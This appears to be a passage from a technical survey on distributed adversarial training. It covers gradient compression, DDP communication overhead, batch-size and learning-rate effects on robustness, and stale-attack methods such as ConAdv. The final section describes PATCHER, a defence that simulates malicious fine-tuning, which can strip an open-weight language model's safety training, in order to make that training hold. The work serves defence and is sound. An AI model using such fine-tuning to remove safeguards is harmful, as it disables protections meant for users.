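Zhang and colleagues stress that 8-bit quantization lowered the PGD model's robust accuracy by only 0.55 points, but it also lowered clean accuracy by 7.2 points, a large loss for cutting the whole epoch from 1,960 to about 1,650 seconds. The FGSM model lost 3.9 points of robust accuracy and 7.9 points of clean accuracy. Quantizing to 16 bits did much less harm, but clean accuracy still fell by 2.0 points with PGD and 3.3 with FGSM. That is more than such fine rounding should cause, so something else may have differed between the runs.

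Sending gradients at 16 bits also saved little time, about 5% for PGD and 1% for FGSM, even though it halved the data. This is probably because quantized gradients don't fit into a ring, which works by adding partial sums. The sum of several quantized gradients, each with its own length, is no longer a quantized gradient. The data volumes that Zhang and colleagues list fit a simpler exchange, in which each of the six machines sends its whole gradient to the other five. At 16 bits, that is 256 MB per machine per update, or about 850 seconds per epoch over 1 Gbps ethernet, which matches the measured time.

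A similar calculation explains why quantizing in both directions was slower than not quantizing. A machine acting as the server has to receive five 8-bit gradients of 26 MB each and then send five back. This takes about two seconds per update over one ethernet link, compared with 1.4 seconds for a full-precision ring.

Converting gradients to an ordinary 16-bit format avoids the problem with rings, because FP16 numbers can be added piece by piece. PyTorch includes functions that convert the gradients to FP16 or BF16 for the all-reduce and then convert the result back. This should halve the data without the random rounding, since each entry keeps its own exponent. Running the forward and backward passes in half precision doesn't shrink the exchanged gradients, because the gradients of FP32 weights are also in FP32. Measurements of FP16 exchange in adversarial training are hard to find, and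 the accuracy results above don't show how well it works.

### Traffic the attack shouldn't cause

These estimates all assume that the attack passes require no communication between GPUs. The usual tools can break that assumption without warning because they are designed for ordinary training, where every backward pass leads to a weight update.

PyTorch users normally wrap the network in DistributedDataParallel (DDP). As PyTorch's *Distributed Data Parallel* (2026) explains, DDP attaches a small function, or hook, to every weight tensor and groups the tensors into buckets. When the backward pass has computed every gradient in a bucket, the hooks start an all-reduce for that bucket, and DDP writes the averaged gradients into the weights' `.grad` fields at the end.

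A PGD loop that calls `loss.backward()` on the wrapped network therefore averages the weight gradients at every attack step and then discards them. With PGD-7, each update takes eight all-reduces instead of one. On the ethernet cluster above, communication for PGD-4 would rise from 898 seconds per epoch to about 4,500.

Running the attack on the unwrapped network, which DDP keeps as `.module`, and asking only for the pixel gradient avoids this:

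```python
net = DDP(model, device_ids=[rank])

# attack: local network only, no communication
net.module.eval()
delta = pgd_attack(net.module, x, y, eps, alpha, K)

# weight update: through the wrapper, one all-reduce
net.train()
opt.zero_grad()
loss = F.cross_entropy(net(x + delta), y)
loss.backward()
opt.step()
```

Here `pgd_attack` is the attack loop from the single-GPU code, which calls `torch.autograd.grad`. The DDP documentation warns that the wrapper doesn't support this function, which puzzled a user in the forum thread *DistributedDataParallel with autograd.grad*. The restriction applies to weight gradients, which `autograd.grad` returns without averaging them across GPUs. An attack needs only the local pixel gradient, so it doesn't require averaging. The final pass must still use `backward()` through the wrapper, or each GPU will apply its own gradient and the model copies will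 diverge.

Code that has to attack through the DDP wrapper can use its `no_sync()` context, which turns off gradient averaging. The forward pass must also run inside the context, because the setting at that point decides whether the later backward pass communicates, as an example in the thread *DistributedDataParallel.no_sync with multiple forwards* shows. Many users had put only the backward call inside, so developers added a warning to the documentation in PyTorch's *Add warning that no_sync() should include forward*. Calls to `backward()` inside `no_sync()` still add weight gradients to `.grad`, so the code must clear them before the final pass.

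The `find_unused_parameters` setting keeps DDP from waiting for gradients that never arrive. It is a poor fix for errors caused by freezing weights during the attack, because DDP still reduces every bucket when the setting is on and also searches the network's graph on each forward pass.

One way batch normalization can cause communication is through its stored averages. By default, DDP copies these from one GPU to all the others at the start of a forward pass, as the thread *DistributedDataParallel broadcast_buffers* describes. The amount of data is small, but the GPUs have to wait for one another. Calling `.module` in the attack skips this step.

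Synchronized batch normalization requires more communication. It computes the mean and standard deviation over the images on all GPUs, which helps when each GPU has only a few, but every such layer then communicates in every forward and backward pass. ResNet-50 has 53 batch normalization layers, so a PGD-7 update would involve 424 exchanges in the forward passes alone. Calling `.module` doesn't avoid them, because the layers themselves communicate. According to PyTorch's *SyncBatchNorm*, the layers synchronize only in training mode, so using `eval()` during the attack reduces the 424 exchanges to the 53 of the final pass. It also prevents the program from hanging if one GPU stops its attack early, because the other GPUs no longer wait for its statistics.

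Compilation can slow the remaining gradient exchange. DDP saves time by sending finished buckets of gradients while the backward pass is still working on earlier layers. A compiled backward pass runs as one block, so by default the hooks that trigger these sends would fire only after it ended. PyTorch's compiler avoids this by splitting the graph at the bucket boundaries, but only if the code wraps the network in DDP before compiling it.

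Adversarial training gains less from this overlap than ordinary training does, because only the last of the K+1 passes sends weight gradients. On the ethernet cluster, the backward part of one pass takes roughly 140 seconds per epoch, so at most that much of the 898 seconds of communication could overlap with it.

The choice of communication library matters as well. PyTorch recommends NCCL, NVIDIA's library for exchanging data between GPUs, as the fastest option.

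A short timing test catches most of these faults. It times a few dozen updates with K = 1 and K = 7 on a single GPU, then on all the GPUs with the same number of images per GPU. The six extra attack steps should add the same time per update in both cases. If they add noticeably more on many GPUs, the GPUs are probably communicating during the attack.

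## Choosing a batch size that keeps the model robust

Adding GPUs usually enlarges the global batch, because a GPU works most efficiently with many images in each pass. The six-machine runs in the previous section used 3,072 images per update, compared with 512 on one machine. Enlarging the batch can lower robust accuracy by several points, but most of the drop comes from training settings that no longer suit the batch. In published tests, adjusting those settings reduced the drop from as much as six points to about one.

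### Fewer updates and sharper minima

If the number of epochs stays fixed, a batch M times larger gives M times fewer weight updates. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, so 30 epochs take 75,000 updates with batches of 512 and 12,500 with batches of 3,072.

Larger batches also make each update less noisy. The gradient of a batch is an average over a random sample of images, so it differs from the gradient over the whole training set by a random error that shrinks as the sample grows. Let n be the number of training images, N the global batch, η the learning rate, g the gradient over the whole training set and σ² the variance of one image's gradient. If g barely changes during an epoch, its n/N updates add up to

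$$\text{movement}\approx\frac{n}{N}\,\eta\,g = n\,g\,\frac{\eta}{N},\qquad \text{noise variance}\approx\frac{n}{N}\,\eta^2\,\frac{\sigma^2}{N}=n\,\sigma^2\Big(\frac{\eta}{N}\Big)^2$$

The weights' movement per epoch and the noise variance per epoch depend on the learning rate η and the batch size N only through the ratio η/N. Quadrupling the batch at the same learning rate cuts the movement by a factor of 4 and the noise variance by a factor of 16.

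A common theory holds that noise helps by moving the weights out of sharp minima, where the training loss is low but rises steeply if the weights change slightly. The loss on test images has a slightly different shape, so weights in a sharp minimum may do badly on those images. The usual measure of sharpness is λ, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights). Moving the weights a distance r in the most sharply curved direction raises the loss by about λr²/2.

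Yao, Gholami and colleagues (2018), in *Hessian-based Analysis of Large Batch Training and Robustness to Adversaries*, measured this effect in ordinary training. They trained a small network on CIFAR-10 at eight batch sizes, each time until training loss reached 0.001, then attacked it with FGSM. The table shows the results for five of the eight batch sizes.

| Batch | λ on training images | Clean accuracy | FGSM, ε = 0.01 | FGSM, ε = 0.02 |
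|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.64 | 77.68% | 42.70% | 30.38% |
| 64 | 0.77 | 77.32% | 44.76% | 32.59% |
| 256 | 3.34 | 78.54% | 34.94% | 19.99% |
| 1,024 | 51.67 | 78.50% | 21.57% | 8.40% |
| 2,048 | 80.18 | 77.31% | 16.31% | 3.77% |

At r = 0.1, the loss would rise by about 0.003 for the smallest batch and 0.40 for the largest. Clean accuracy hardly changed, but accuracy under attack at ε = 0.02 (about 5/255) fell from 30% to 4%.

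It is doubtful how much of this carries over to adversarial training. Yao and colleagues used the same training conditions for every batch size, apparently including the learning rate, so the larger batches also had a much lower η/N. Their networks had no defence, and FGSM is a weak test of such networks. They saw no difference with a ten-step attack in this experiment, but on another CIFAR-10 network in the same paper it lowered accuracy from 15.25% to 4.46%. A second test, with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, also found less robustness at larger batches, but its test results for batches of 256 and 512 images are identical, which suggests a copying error.

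The link between sharpness and robustness is also uncertain. Yao and colleagues point out that curvature with respect to the weights need not affect robustness to changes in the input. For the loss (θx − y)², with one weight θ and one input x, the curvature is 2x² in the weight and 2θ² in the input, so either can be large while the other is small. They also acknowledge earlier work showing that rescaling a network's weights can make a minimum arbitrarily sharp without changing its predictions. This matters less when comparing runs of the same network.

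Adversarial training moved the tested networks to flatter regions of the loss landscape, and in a preliminary test it did better than ordinary training at large batch sizes. Flatter minima might therefore offset part of the harm from a large batch.

### Scaling the learning rate with the batch

The linear scaling rule keeps η/N constant: if the batch grows by a factor of k, so does the learning rate. A rate of 0.1 for 128 images becomes 0.4 for 512. To see why this works, compare k small updates with one large one. If g₁ to g_k are the gradients of k small batches, the two procedures give

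$$\theta-\eta\,(g_1+\dots+g_k)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \theta-k\eta\cdot\frac{g_1+\dots+g_k}{k}$$

which are equal if all k gradients come from the same weights. In practice, each small update changes the weights before the next gradient, so the rule is only an approximation.

The approximation is worst at the start of training, when the gradients change fastest. Warmup reduces this problem by raising the learning rate gradually. For target rates above 0.2, Zhang and colleagues raised the rate linearly over five epochs, so a target of 0.4 means 0.08, 0.16, 0.24, 0.32 and 0.40. Even with warmup, the rule fails at high enough learning rates, because the loss diverges whatever the batch size.

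Pang and colleagues tested the rule in adversarial training on CIFAR-10. They trained two networks for 110 epochs at four batch sizes, once with a fixed learning rate of 0.1 and once with a rate that scaled with batch size and equaled 0.1 at 128 images. The table gives accuracy under PGD-10 at ε = 8/255.

| Batch | ResNet-18, fixed rate | ResNet-18, scaled rate | WRN-34-10, fixed rate | WRN-34-10, scaled rate |
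|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 51.31% | 52.48% | 54.69% | 54.86% |
| 128 | 53.58% | 53.58% | 56.60% | 56.60% |
| 256 | 52.20% | 52.52% | 52.90% | 56.09% |
| 512 | 50.69% | 53.36% | 50.17% | 55.49% |

When the batch size rose from 128 to 512 images at a fixed learning rate, the larger network lost 6.4 points and the smaller one lost 2.9. Scaling the learning rate recovered 5.3 points for the larger network and all but 0.2 for the smaller one, so most of the loss came from a learning rate that was too low for the batch.

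At the fixed learning rate, clean accuracy rose slightly as the batch size grew from 128 to 512, from 82.52% to 83.40% on ResNet-18 and from 86.07% to 86.29% on WRN-34-10, so it would not have revealed a loss of robustness.

The experiment tested batches no larger than 512 images and measured robustness only with PGD-10. Batches of 64 did worse than batches of 128 even with a scaled learning rate, perhaps because the other settings came from a recipe for 128. Warmup made little difference at 128. With 10 to 20 epochs of it, ResNet-18 scored between 48.12% and 48.37% under AutoAttack, compared with 48.51% without.

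### Layer-wise learning rates on ImageNet

A single learning rate may suit some layers and not others. If a layer has small weights and large gradients, a high rate can change it drastically in one update. Layer-wise adaptive learning rates prevent this by setting the length of each layer's step in proportion to the size of its weights. Zhang and colleagues used

$$\theta_{t+1,i}=\theta_{t,i}-\eta_t\,\frac{\tau(\lVert\theta_{t,i}\rVert_2)}{\lVert u_{t,i}\rVert_2}\,u_{t,i},\qquad \tau(z)=\min\{\max\{z,\,c_l\},\,c_u\}$$

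Here θ_{t,i} contains the weights of layer i at update t, and u_{t,i} is the direction the optimizer proposes for them. The function τ keeps the weight norm between a lower limit c_l and an upper limit c_u, which are set to 0 and 10.

Suppose one layer's weights have length 5, another's have length 0.2, and the proposed update has length 0.5 for both. With an ordinary learning rate of 0.1, each layer moves by 0.05, which is 1% of the first layer's length and 25% of the second's. With layer-wise rates and η = 0.01, the first layer moves by 0.05 and the second by 0.002, or 1% of each layer's length. A layer of length 40 would move by 0.1, or 0.25%, because τ is capped at 10.

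The optimizer LAMB computes u with Adam, which divides a running average of the gradient by a running estimate of its size. LARS applies a similar scaling to stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum.

Zhang and colleagues compared LAMB with conventional training on ImageNet, using ResNet-50, ε = 2/255 and 30 epochs. Each figure is the average of three runs.

| Training attack | Global batch | Layer-wise rates | Clean | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
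|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-4 | 512 | no | 62.70% | 40.38% | 37.46% |
| PGD-4 | 3,072 | no | 57.09% | 34.02% | 30.98% |
| PGD-4 | 3,072 | yes | 63.75% | 38.45% | 36.04% |
| FGSM | 512 | no | 58.99% | 40.78% | 37.18% |
| FGSM | 3,072 | no | 55.04% | 35.03% | 32.16% |
| FGSM | 3,072 | yes | 58.02% | 40.27% | 36.02% |

With PGD training, the larger batch lowered accuracy under AutoAttack by 6.5 points, and layer-wise learning rates recovered 5.1 of them. With FGSM training, accuracy fell by 5.0 points, and layer-wise rates recovered 3.9. The remaining 1.2-point gap for FGSM is within the variation between runs, which was about 1.5 points under PGD-10. PGD training varied by only about 0.5 points, so its remaining 1.4-point gap is probably real.

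The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of layer-wise scaling, because the small-batch runs used SGD with momentum and the layer-wise runs used LAMB. Zhang's group tuned the learning rate for both, but their training details list no rates for the large-batch runs without layer-wise scaling. If those runs kept the small-batch rate, the linear scaling rule alone might have recovered much of the loss, as it did on CIFAR-10.

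Zhang and colleagues also tried the large-batch SGD recipe of Xie and colleagues, which followed a standard recipe for ordinary ImageNet training. With FGSM attacks, the SGD recipe lost more accuracy than LAMB, the layer-wise method, as the number of machines grew.

The Adam part of LAMB is unlikely to explain the gain. In small-batch tests by Pang and colleagues, a ResNet-18 reached 48.51% accuracy under AutoAttack when trained with SGD and momentum, compared with 44.04% with Adam and 42.39% with AdamW. A large-batch comparison of LARS and LAMB in adversarial training would be useful, since LARS keeps the SGD direction.

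### What the convergence theorem guarantees

Zhang and colleagues also proved a theorem about their method. It bounds how large the gradient of the adversarial loss Ψ can be on average over T updates:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\nabla_\theta\Psi(\theta_t)\rVert_2^2=\mathcal{O}\Big(\frac{1}{\sqrt T}+\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{MB}}+e\Big)$$

M is the number of machines, B is the smallest batch on any machine, σ² bounds the gradient noise and e measures how far the attack falls short of the worst perturbation. (The full version has another term for gradient quantization, which is negligible at 32 bits.)

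By the theorem, the gradient becomes small on average given enough updates, a large enough global batch and a strong enough attack. The weights then spend much of the run near points where small changes to them barely affect the adversarial loss. These points need not be good minima, and the theorem doesn't cover accuracy on test images.

The proof assumes that the gradient of Ψ changes gradually as the weights change, and that each machine's gradient is correct on average with limited noise. It also assumes that each image's loss has a single peak as a function of the perturbation, and that the attack gets close to that peak. Real networks don't satisfy the single-peak assumption. Zhang's group justify the assumption by noting that an extra penalty on the perturbation could enforce it, but standard PGD training has no such penalty.

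The theorem doesn't quite cover the paper's experiments. The detailed bound divides by c_l, which was set to 0 in the experiments, so the bound becomes infinite. A positive c_l below every layer's weight norm would fix this without changing the training, though the bound could be very loose. The proof also leaves out momentum, which the experiments used.

Even taken at face value, the theorem implies a benefit from larger batches only if the number of updates, T, stays the same. Raising the global batch from 512 to 3,072 divides the noise term by √6, or about 2.4. But with the same number of epochs, T is six times smaller, so the first term grows sixfold. Keeping T the same requires six times as many epochs.

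### Cyclic schedules need enough updates

The short cyclic schedules described earlier work poorly with very large batches. Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with FGSM and a cyclic learning rate, and found much lower accuracy at large batch sizes, which they attribute to the smaller number of updates. A 30-epoch cycle has about 11,700 updates with batches of 128 but only about 730 with batches of 2,048. If the learning rate peaks two fifths of the way through, it has to rise from zero to its maximum in about 290 updates at the larger batch size. For their ImageNet runs they switched to a stepwise schedule, dividing the rate by ten at epochs 20, 25 and 28, and used early stopping with FGSM.

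More training data can make up for a larger batch, because each epoch then contains more updates. When Zhang's group added 500,000 unlabelled images to CIFAR-10, a WRN-28-10 trained with batches of 1,536 reached 58.35% under AutoAttack. The published model they were following reached 59.53%, and Pang and colleagues list its batch size as 256. A batch six times larger therefore lowered robust accuracy by about 1.2 points.

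A ResNet-18 trained with batches of 24,576 images got only about 22 updates per epoch and reached 45.23% accuracy under AutoAttack. The ResNet-18 that Pang's group trained with batches of 128 and no extra data reached 48.51%. The recipes differ in other ways too, but it seems that ten times as much data didn't make up for so few updates.

Extra GPUs can also process more copies of each image instead of more images. This helps with randomized smoothing, a defence that classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote. The vote provably resists perturbations up to some L2 length. Zhang and colleagues trained such a classifier with 20 noisy copies per image, compared with two for the baseline. At the lower of two noise levels, provable accuracy for perturbations up to length 0.15 rose from 76.2% to 78.4%. The gains at other lengths were mostly smaller.

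### Separating the causes

Three things can change when the batch grows: the number of updates, the learning rate relative to the batch, and the size of the batch normalization group, which is the per-GPU batch size unless the layers synchronize across GPUs. The table compares the experiments on these three points.

| Experiment | Updates | Learning rate | Normalization group | Change in robust accuracy |
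|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 512 to 3,072 | 6× fewer | not listed | about 85 in both | −6.5 points (AutoAttack) |
| Same, with LAMB | 6× fewer | retuned | about 85 in both | −1.4 points (AutoAttack) |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10, 128 to 512 | 4× fewer | unchanged | 4× larger on one GPU | −6.4 points (PGD-10) |
| Same, with scaled rate | 4× fewer | 4× higher | 4× larger on one GPU | −1.1 points (PGD-10) |
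| CIFAR-10, ordinary training, 16 to 2,048 | until the same training loss | apparently unchanged | 128× larger on one GPU | −26.6 points (FGSM) |

The two WRN-34-10 rows differ only in the learning rate, so the rate accounts for 5.3 of the 6.4 points. The number of updates, the normalization group and chance variation together explain at most about a point. If the ImageNet runs with PGD used unsynchronized normalization layers, which are PyTorch's default, the normalization group stayed the same and can't explain the 6.5-point loss.

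*Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* (2019) concludes that handling normalization correctly is essential for robust training on large datasets such as ImageNet, so it is sensible to keep the number of images per GPU fixed while testing a larger global batch. Gradient accumulation makes this possible on a single GPU by adding up the weight gradients of several small batches before each update, which enlarges the global batch without changing how many images are normalized together. This saves no time, but it lets someone measure how much a large batch reduces accuracy before renting more GPUs.

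Large batches can also worsen robust overfitting. *How Learning Dynamics Drive Adversarially Robust Generalization?* (2024) compared batches of 64, 128 and 256 in adversarial training. Larger batches had less gradient noise and lost more robustness late in the run. The paper suggests that noise keeps the weights spread over a wider region, and that without it they settle too quickly into sharp directions, especially after the learning rate drops. If so, early stopping should reduce the robustness gap between batch sizes.

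*Revisiting Adversarial Training under Long-Tailed Distributions* (2024), which studies datasets where some classes have far fewer images than others, found similar results for batches of 64 and 128 and worse results for larger ones. This is consistent with the results of Pang and colleagues at a fixed learning rate. The field still lacks an ImageNet-scale experiment that tunes the learning rate separately for each batch size and gives some of the large-batch runs as many updates as the small-batch runs.

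### Batch sizes in large runs

Small batches are still the norm on CIFAR-10. Of the 21 published methods whose settings Pang and colleagues collected in 2020, 11 used batches of 128 images and none used more than 256. Pan and Yao's 2026 benchmark of fast methods also used 128.

ImageNet runs have long used larger batches. Kannan and colleagues trained with batches of 1,600 images and RMSProp, an optimizer that divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its size. Their learning rate started at 0.045 and fell by 6% every two epochs. Xie and colleagues used SGD with their 4,096-image batch but didn't train with a smaller batch for comparison, so their result doesn't show whether the large batch reduced accuracy. Their longer run also had nearly three times as many updates as the 3,072-image runs of Zhang and colleagues.

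The largest CIFAR-10 runs use batches of one or two thousand images. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained wide residual networks on up to 500 million images, nearly all from generative models. Their best model reached 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack, about three points above the previous record. They used SGD with Nesterov momentum and a cyclic learning-rate schedule, and found the batch sizes and learning rates in this table by searching over settings. The last two columns, added for comparison, show the number of updates per epoch and the learning rate that linear scaling from 0.1 at 128 images would give.

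| Training images | Batch | Chosen rate | Updates | Rate under linear scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1,024 | 0.3 | 9,800 | 0.8 |
| 100 million | 2,048 | 0.2 | 48,800 | 1.6 |
| 300 million | 2,048 | 0.1 | 146,500 | 1.6 |

The chosen learning rates are far below those given by the linear scaling rule, and they fall as the dataset grows. One likely reason is that these runs use nearly every image only once, so they have little need for noise to prevent overfitting. The longer runs also have enough updates to make progress at a low rate. The cyclic schedule worked with these large batches, presumably because even the shorter runs had thousands of updates.

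Larger batches also need more careful tuning. *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* (2025) varied the learning rate and two other settings of the Adam optimizer in ordinary language-model training, with batches from 1 to 4,096. Small batches gave a low loss over a wider range of all three settings. The suggested reason is that large batches need large steps, and the gradient's prediction is less accurate further from the current weights. Adversarial training may behave differently, but trying only one or two learning rates could easily make a large batch look worse than it is.

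### A rule for choosing

The safest choice is the batch size and learning rate of a published recipe for the same dataset and a similar network. For PGD training on CIFAR-10, these are 128 images and 0.1. Extra GPUs can first split this batch, which leaves the number of updates and the learning rate unchanged. Splitting stops helping once each GPU has too few images to run efficiently or to give batch normalization reliable statistics. Xie's group used as few as 32 images per GPU.

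If there are still GPUs to spare, the batch can grow as follows.

1. Up to about four times the recipe's batch, multiply the learning rate by the same factor, and use a five-epoch warmup if the result is above 0.2. Also try half that rate, since the best rate may be lower in long runs. The expected cost is about a point of robust accuracy or less.
2. Beyond four times, use LAMB or LARS with a stepwise schedule, and tune the learning rate again. The expected cost is one to two points at six times the batch, and there is little evidence for anything larger.
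3. Check the total number of updates. If it falls to a few thousand or less, add epochs or data before adding GPUs.

A large batch on one GPU in FP16 also calls for the summed attack loss described earlier.

How small a batch is practical depends on the network between machines. With 36 GPUs and an ImageNet recipe for 512 images, splitting the batch would leave only 14 images on each GPU. Giving each GPU 32 images makes a global batch of 1,152, and a recipe learning rate of 0.1 would scale to 0.225. Thirty epochs then contain about 33,000 updates, compared with 12,500 at 3,072 images, so the GPUs exchange gradients 2.7 times as often. On the fast interconnect from the previous section, this would raise communication from 15 to about 40 seconds per epoch, which is worthwhile for the extra updates. On ethernet, communication would rise from about 900 to 2,400 seconds, longer than the computation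 itself, so the larger batch with LAMB is the better choice.

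## Generating attacks in parallel with weight updates

Once each GPU holds as few images as it can process efficiently, adding more GPUs can't shorten an update further, because its K+1 passes must still run one after another. The way past this limit without taking fewer attack steps is to start each attack early, using stale weights (weights from an earlier update).

### Attacking the next batch early

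Liu and colleagues call their version of this idea Concurrent Adversarial Learning, or ConAdv. Update t runs as follows.

1. The processors already hold the clean images of batch t and adversarial copies of them, made during update t−1.
2. Some processors compute the weight gradient on both sets of images at the current weights θₜ.
3. Meanwhile, others compute the pixel gradients for batch t+1, also at θₜ, and use them to make that batch's adversarial images.
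4. The optimizer moves the weights to θₜ₊₁. The next adversarial images are ready, but they are one update old.

In symbols, with 𝓑ₜ for batch t and x̂(θ) for the adversarial image computed at weights θ:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\frac{\eta}{2}\,\nabla_\theta\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{B}_t}\big[L(\theta_t,x,y)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{B}_t}\big[L(\theta_t,\hat x(\theta_{t-1}),y)\big]\Big)$$

$$\hat x(\theta_t)=x+\alpha\,\nabla_x L(\theta_t,x,y)\qquad\text{for }(x,y)\in\mathcal{B}_{t+1}$$

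The paper prints a plus sign before η/2, which would raise the loss, so it is presumably a misprint.

The first formula gives clean and adversarial images equal weight because the goal was clean accuracy at very large batch sizes, not robustness. Liu and colleagues treat adversarial images as data augmentation that might help large-batch training avoid sharp minima. They also keep separate batch normalization statistics for clean and adversarial images.

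### What staleness costs in theory

The analysis makes four assumptions:

- The pixel gradient changes by at most L_xθ per unit of change in the weights, and the weight gradient by at most L_θx per unit of change in the image. Similar limits hold for the other two combinations.
- Within the perturbation limit, the loss is strongly concave in the image, meaning it has a single peak and curves downwards at a rate of at least μ.
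- The gradient used for an update never has length greater than M.
- The gradient of a batch with ideal attacks is correct on average, with variance at most σ².

Let x*(θ) be the worst-case image at weights θ, and τ the delay in updates. Then

$$\lVert x^*(\theta_t)-x^*(\theta_{t-\tau})\rVert\;\le\;\frac{L_{x\theta}}{\mu}\,\eta\,\tau\,M$$

Each update moves the weights by at most ηM, so τ updates move them by at most ητM. The worst-case image therefore moves by at most ητM·L_xθ/μ, a bound proportional to both the delay τ and the learning rate η.

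The main theorem bounds the average squared gradient of the training loss L_D over T updates:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathbb{E}\lVert\nabla L_D(\theta_t)\rVert^2\le 2\sigma\sqrt{\frac{L\Delta}{T}}+\frac{L_{\theta x}^2}{2}\Big(\frac{\tau M L_{x\theta}}{L\mu}+\sqrt{\frac{\lambda}{\mu}}\Big)^2$$

Here Δ is the gap between the starting loss and the lowest possible loss, L measures the overall smoothness of the loss, and λ measures how far the attack falls short of the worst case. The first term shrinks as training continues, but the second doesn't. If the attack were perfect (λ = 0), doubling the delay would quadruple the second term.

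The staleness term is probably too large late in training, because the proof replaces the learning rate η in it with the largest allowed value, 1/L. Keeping η would give ητML_xθ/μ, which shrinks as the learning rate falls.

The division by μ is a more serious weakness. One-step attacks work best when the loss is nearly linear within the perturbation limit, but μ is then close to zero, so the bound becomes very large. The theorem shows what makes staleness worse, but we can't use it to predict how many updates of delay a real network tolerates.

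### Results on ImageNet

Liu and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 90 epochs on Google's TPU chips with the LARS optimizer. The table gives clean accuracy at four of their seven batch sizes. "Fresh attacks" use the same method without the delay. AutoAugment is a standard set of automatic image transformations.

| Batch | Ordinary | AutoAugment | Fresh attacks | ConAdv | ConAdv and AutoAugment |
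|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1K | 76.9% | 77.5% | 77.4% | 77.4% | 78.5% |
| 32K | 76.6% | 76.9% | 77.3% | 77.3% | 78.3% |
| 64K | 75.3% | 75.6% | 76.2% | 76.2% | 77.3% |
| 96K | 74.3% | 74.3% | 75.3% | 75.3% | 76.2% |

With a batch size of 96K images, ConAdv improved accuracy by a percentage point over ordinary training, while AutoAugment alone did not improve it. Combining the two raised accuracy above 75.9%, the target in the MLPerf speed benchmark.

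ConAdv matched the clean accuracy of fresh attacks to the first decimal at all seven batch sizes, including 96K, where an epoch has only about 13 updates and each one changes the weights a great deal. But clean accuracy is a poor test of whether stale attacks are weaker. When Liu and colleagues varied the perturbation size from 1 to 12 at a batch size of 96K, accuracy stayed between 75.1% and 75.3%, so a stale attack could be much weaker than a fresh one and still give the same result.

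They didn't measure robust accuracy at all. Their one-step attacks could even have caused catastrophic overfitting without any sign of it in these figures.

The running times do show that the delay removes most of the extra time:

| Method | 16K | 32K | 64K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1,194 s | 622 s | not reported |
| Fresh attacks | 1,657 s | 1,191 s | 592 s |
| ConAdv | 1,277 s | 677 s | 227 s |

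ConAdv took 7% longer than ordinary training at a batch size of 16K and 9% longer at 32K, compared with 39% and 91% for fresh attacks. Its time of 227 seconds at 64K is doubtful, because it makes ConAdv 2.6 times as fast as fresh attacks, and overlapping two passes can at most halve the time. It is also a third of ConAdv's time at 32K. The 64K run may have used more chips, or the number may be a misprint.

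In a separate test with enough chips to reach the sequential limit, ConAdv processed 71.3 images per millisecond at a batch size of 2K, compared with 36.1 for training with fresh attacks and 75.7 for ordinary training. With the usual 64 images per processor core, ConAdv was only about 1.5 times as fast as training with fresh attacks. ConAdv saves time by using more processors at once and does not reduce the amount of arithmetic, so it is useful mainly when adding processors no longer shortens a pass.

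### Longer attacks need longer delays

With PGD-7, a delay of one update still leaves seven attack passes to run in sequence per update. A longer delay lets several groups of GPUs attack different future batches at once. The table below shows the effect of the delay, assuming that every pass takes the same time and communication takes none.

| Arrangement for PGD-7 | GPU groups | Passes' time per update | Age of the attack's starting weights |
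|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh attacks | 1 | 8 | 0 updates |
| One group attacks, one updates | 2 | 7 | 1 update |
| Seven groups attack, one updates | 8 | 1 | 7 updates |

The last arrangement is eight times as fast on eight times as many GPUs, so it uses the same number of GPU-hours. Its attacks are computed on older weights, but each group could fetch the newest weights before every attack step, so only the early steps would use weights that are very out of date. Sending each group a full copy of the weights for every pass would be slow on ordinary ethernet. Published tests of such a pipeline on image classifiers are hard to find.

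### PATCHER: attacks on the weights

The clearest measurements of stale attacks come from language models. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) introduces PATCHER, a defence for models whose weights anyone can download. An attacker can remove such a model's safety training by fine-tuning it (training it further) on harmful examples. PATCHER simulates this attack during training, so it perturbs the model's weights rather than its input.

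The sequential version repeats the following cycle 15 times.

1. The attacker copies the model, with weights θ, and fine-tunes the copy on harmful examples for 300 steps, which gives weights θ_att.
2. Subtracting the original weights gives the attack vector δ = θ_att − θ.
3. The defender trains the original model on safe responses for 1,000 updates, keeping δ fixed, with the loss

$$L_{\text{def}}(\theta)=\alpha\,L(\theta+\delta)+(1-\alpha)\,L(\theta),\qquad \alpha=0.5$$

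The first term trains the model to respond safely after an attacker has shifted its weights by δ, and the second keeps it safe when nobody has attacked it.

Reusing δ makes the long attack practical. Each defence update takes two passes, one at θ+δ and one at θ. Running a new 300-step attack for every update would take 302 passes per update, but spreading one attack over 1,000 updates adds only 0.3 passes to each. Pixel perturbations can't be reused this way because each is specific to one image, whereas δ applies to every training example.

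In the parallel version, attacker and defender run on separate GPUs. The defender saves its weights every 1,000 updates, the attacker fine-tunes a copy for 500 steps, and the defender collects the result at its next check. With these settings, each attack is based on weights that are 1,000 updates old when the defender first uses it and 2,000 updates old when the next attack replaces it.

| Method | Time | Total GPU memory |
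|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning on safe responses | 1.00 h | 35.03 GB |
| PATCHER, sequential | 2.25 h | 44.05 GB |
| PATCHER, parallel | 1.55 h | 90.97 GB |

Running the two stages in parallel cut the time by 31.1%, but the parallel run still took 55% longer than ordinary fine-tuning. If each process used one GPU, the parallel run used 3.1 GPU-hours, compared with 2.25 for the sequential one.

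The time saved is larger than expected from the number of passes. The sequential version makes about 2.3 passes per update, which fits its measured time well, but moving the attack to another GPU removes only 0.3 of them, or 13%. Part of the difference may come from the start of the parallel run, when the defender makes one pass per update because no attack has arrived yet. Copying and saving models may also slow the sequential version.

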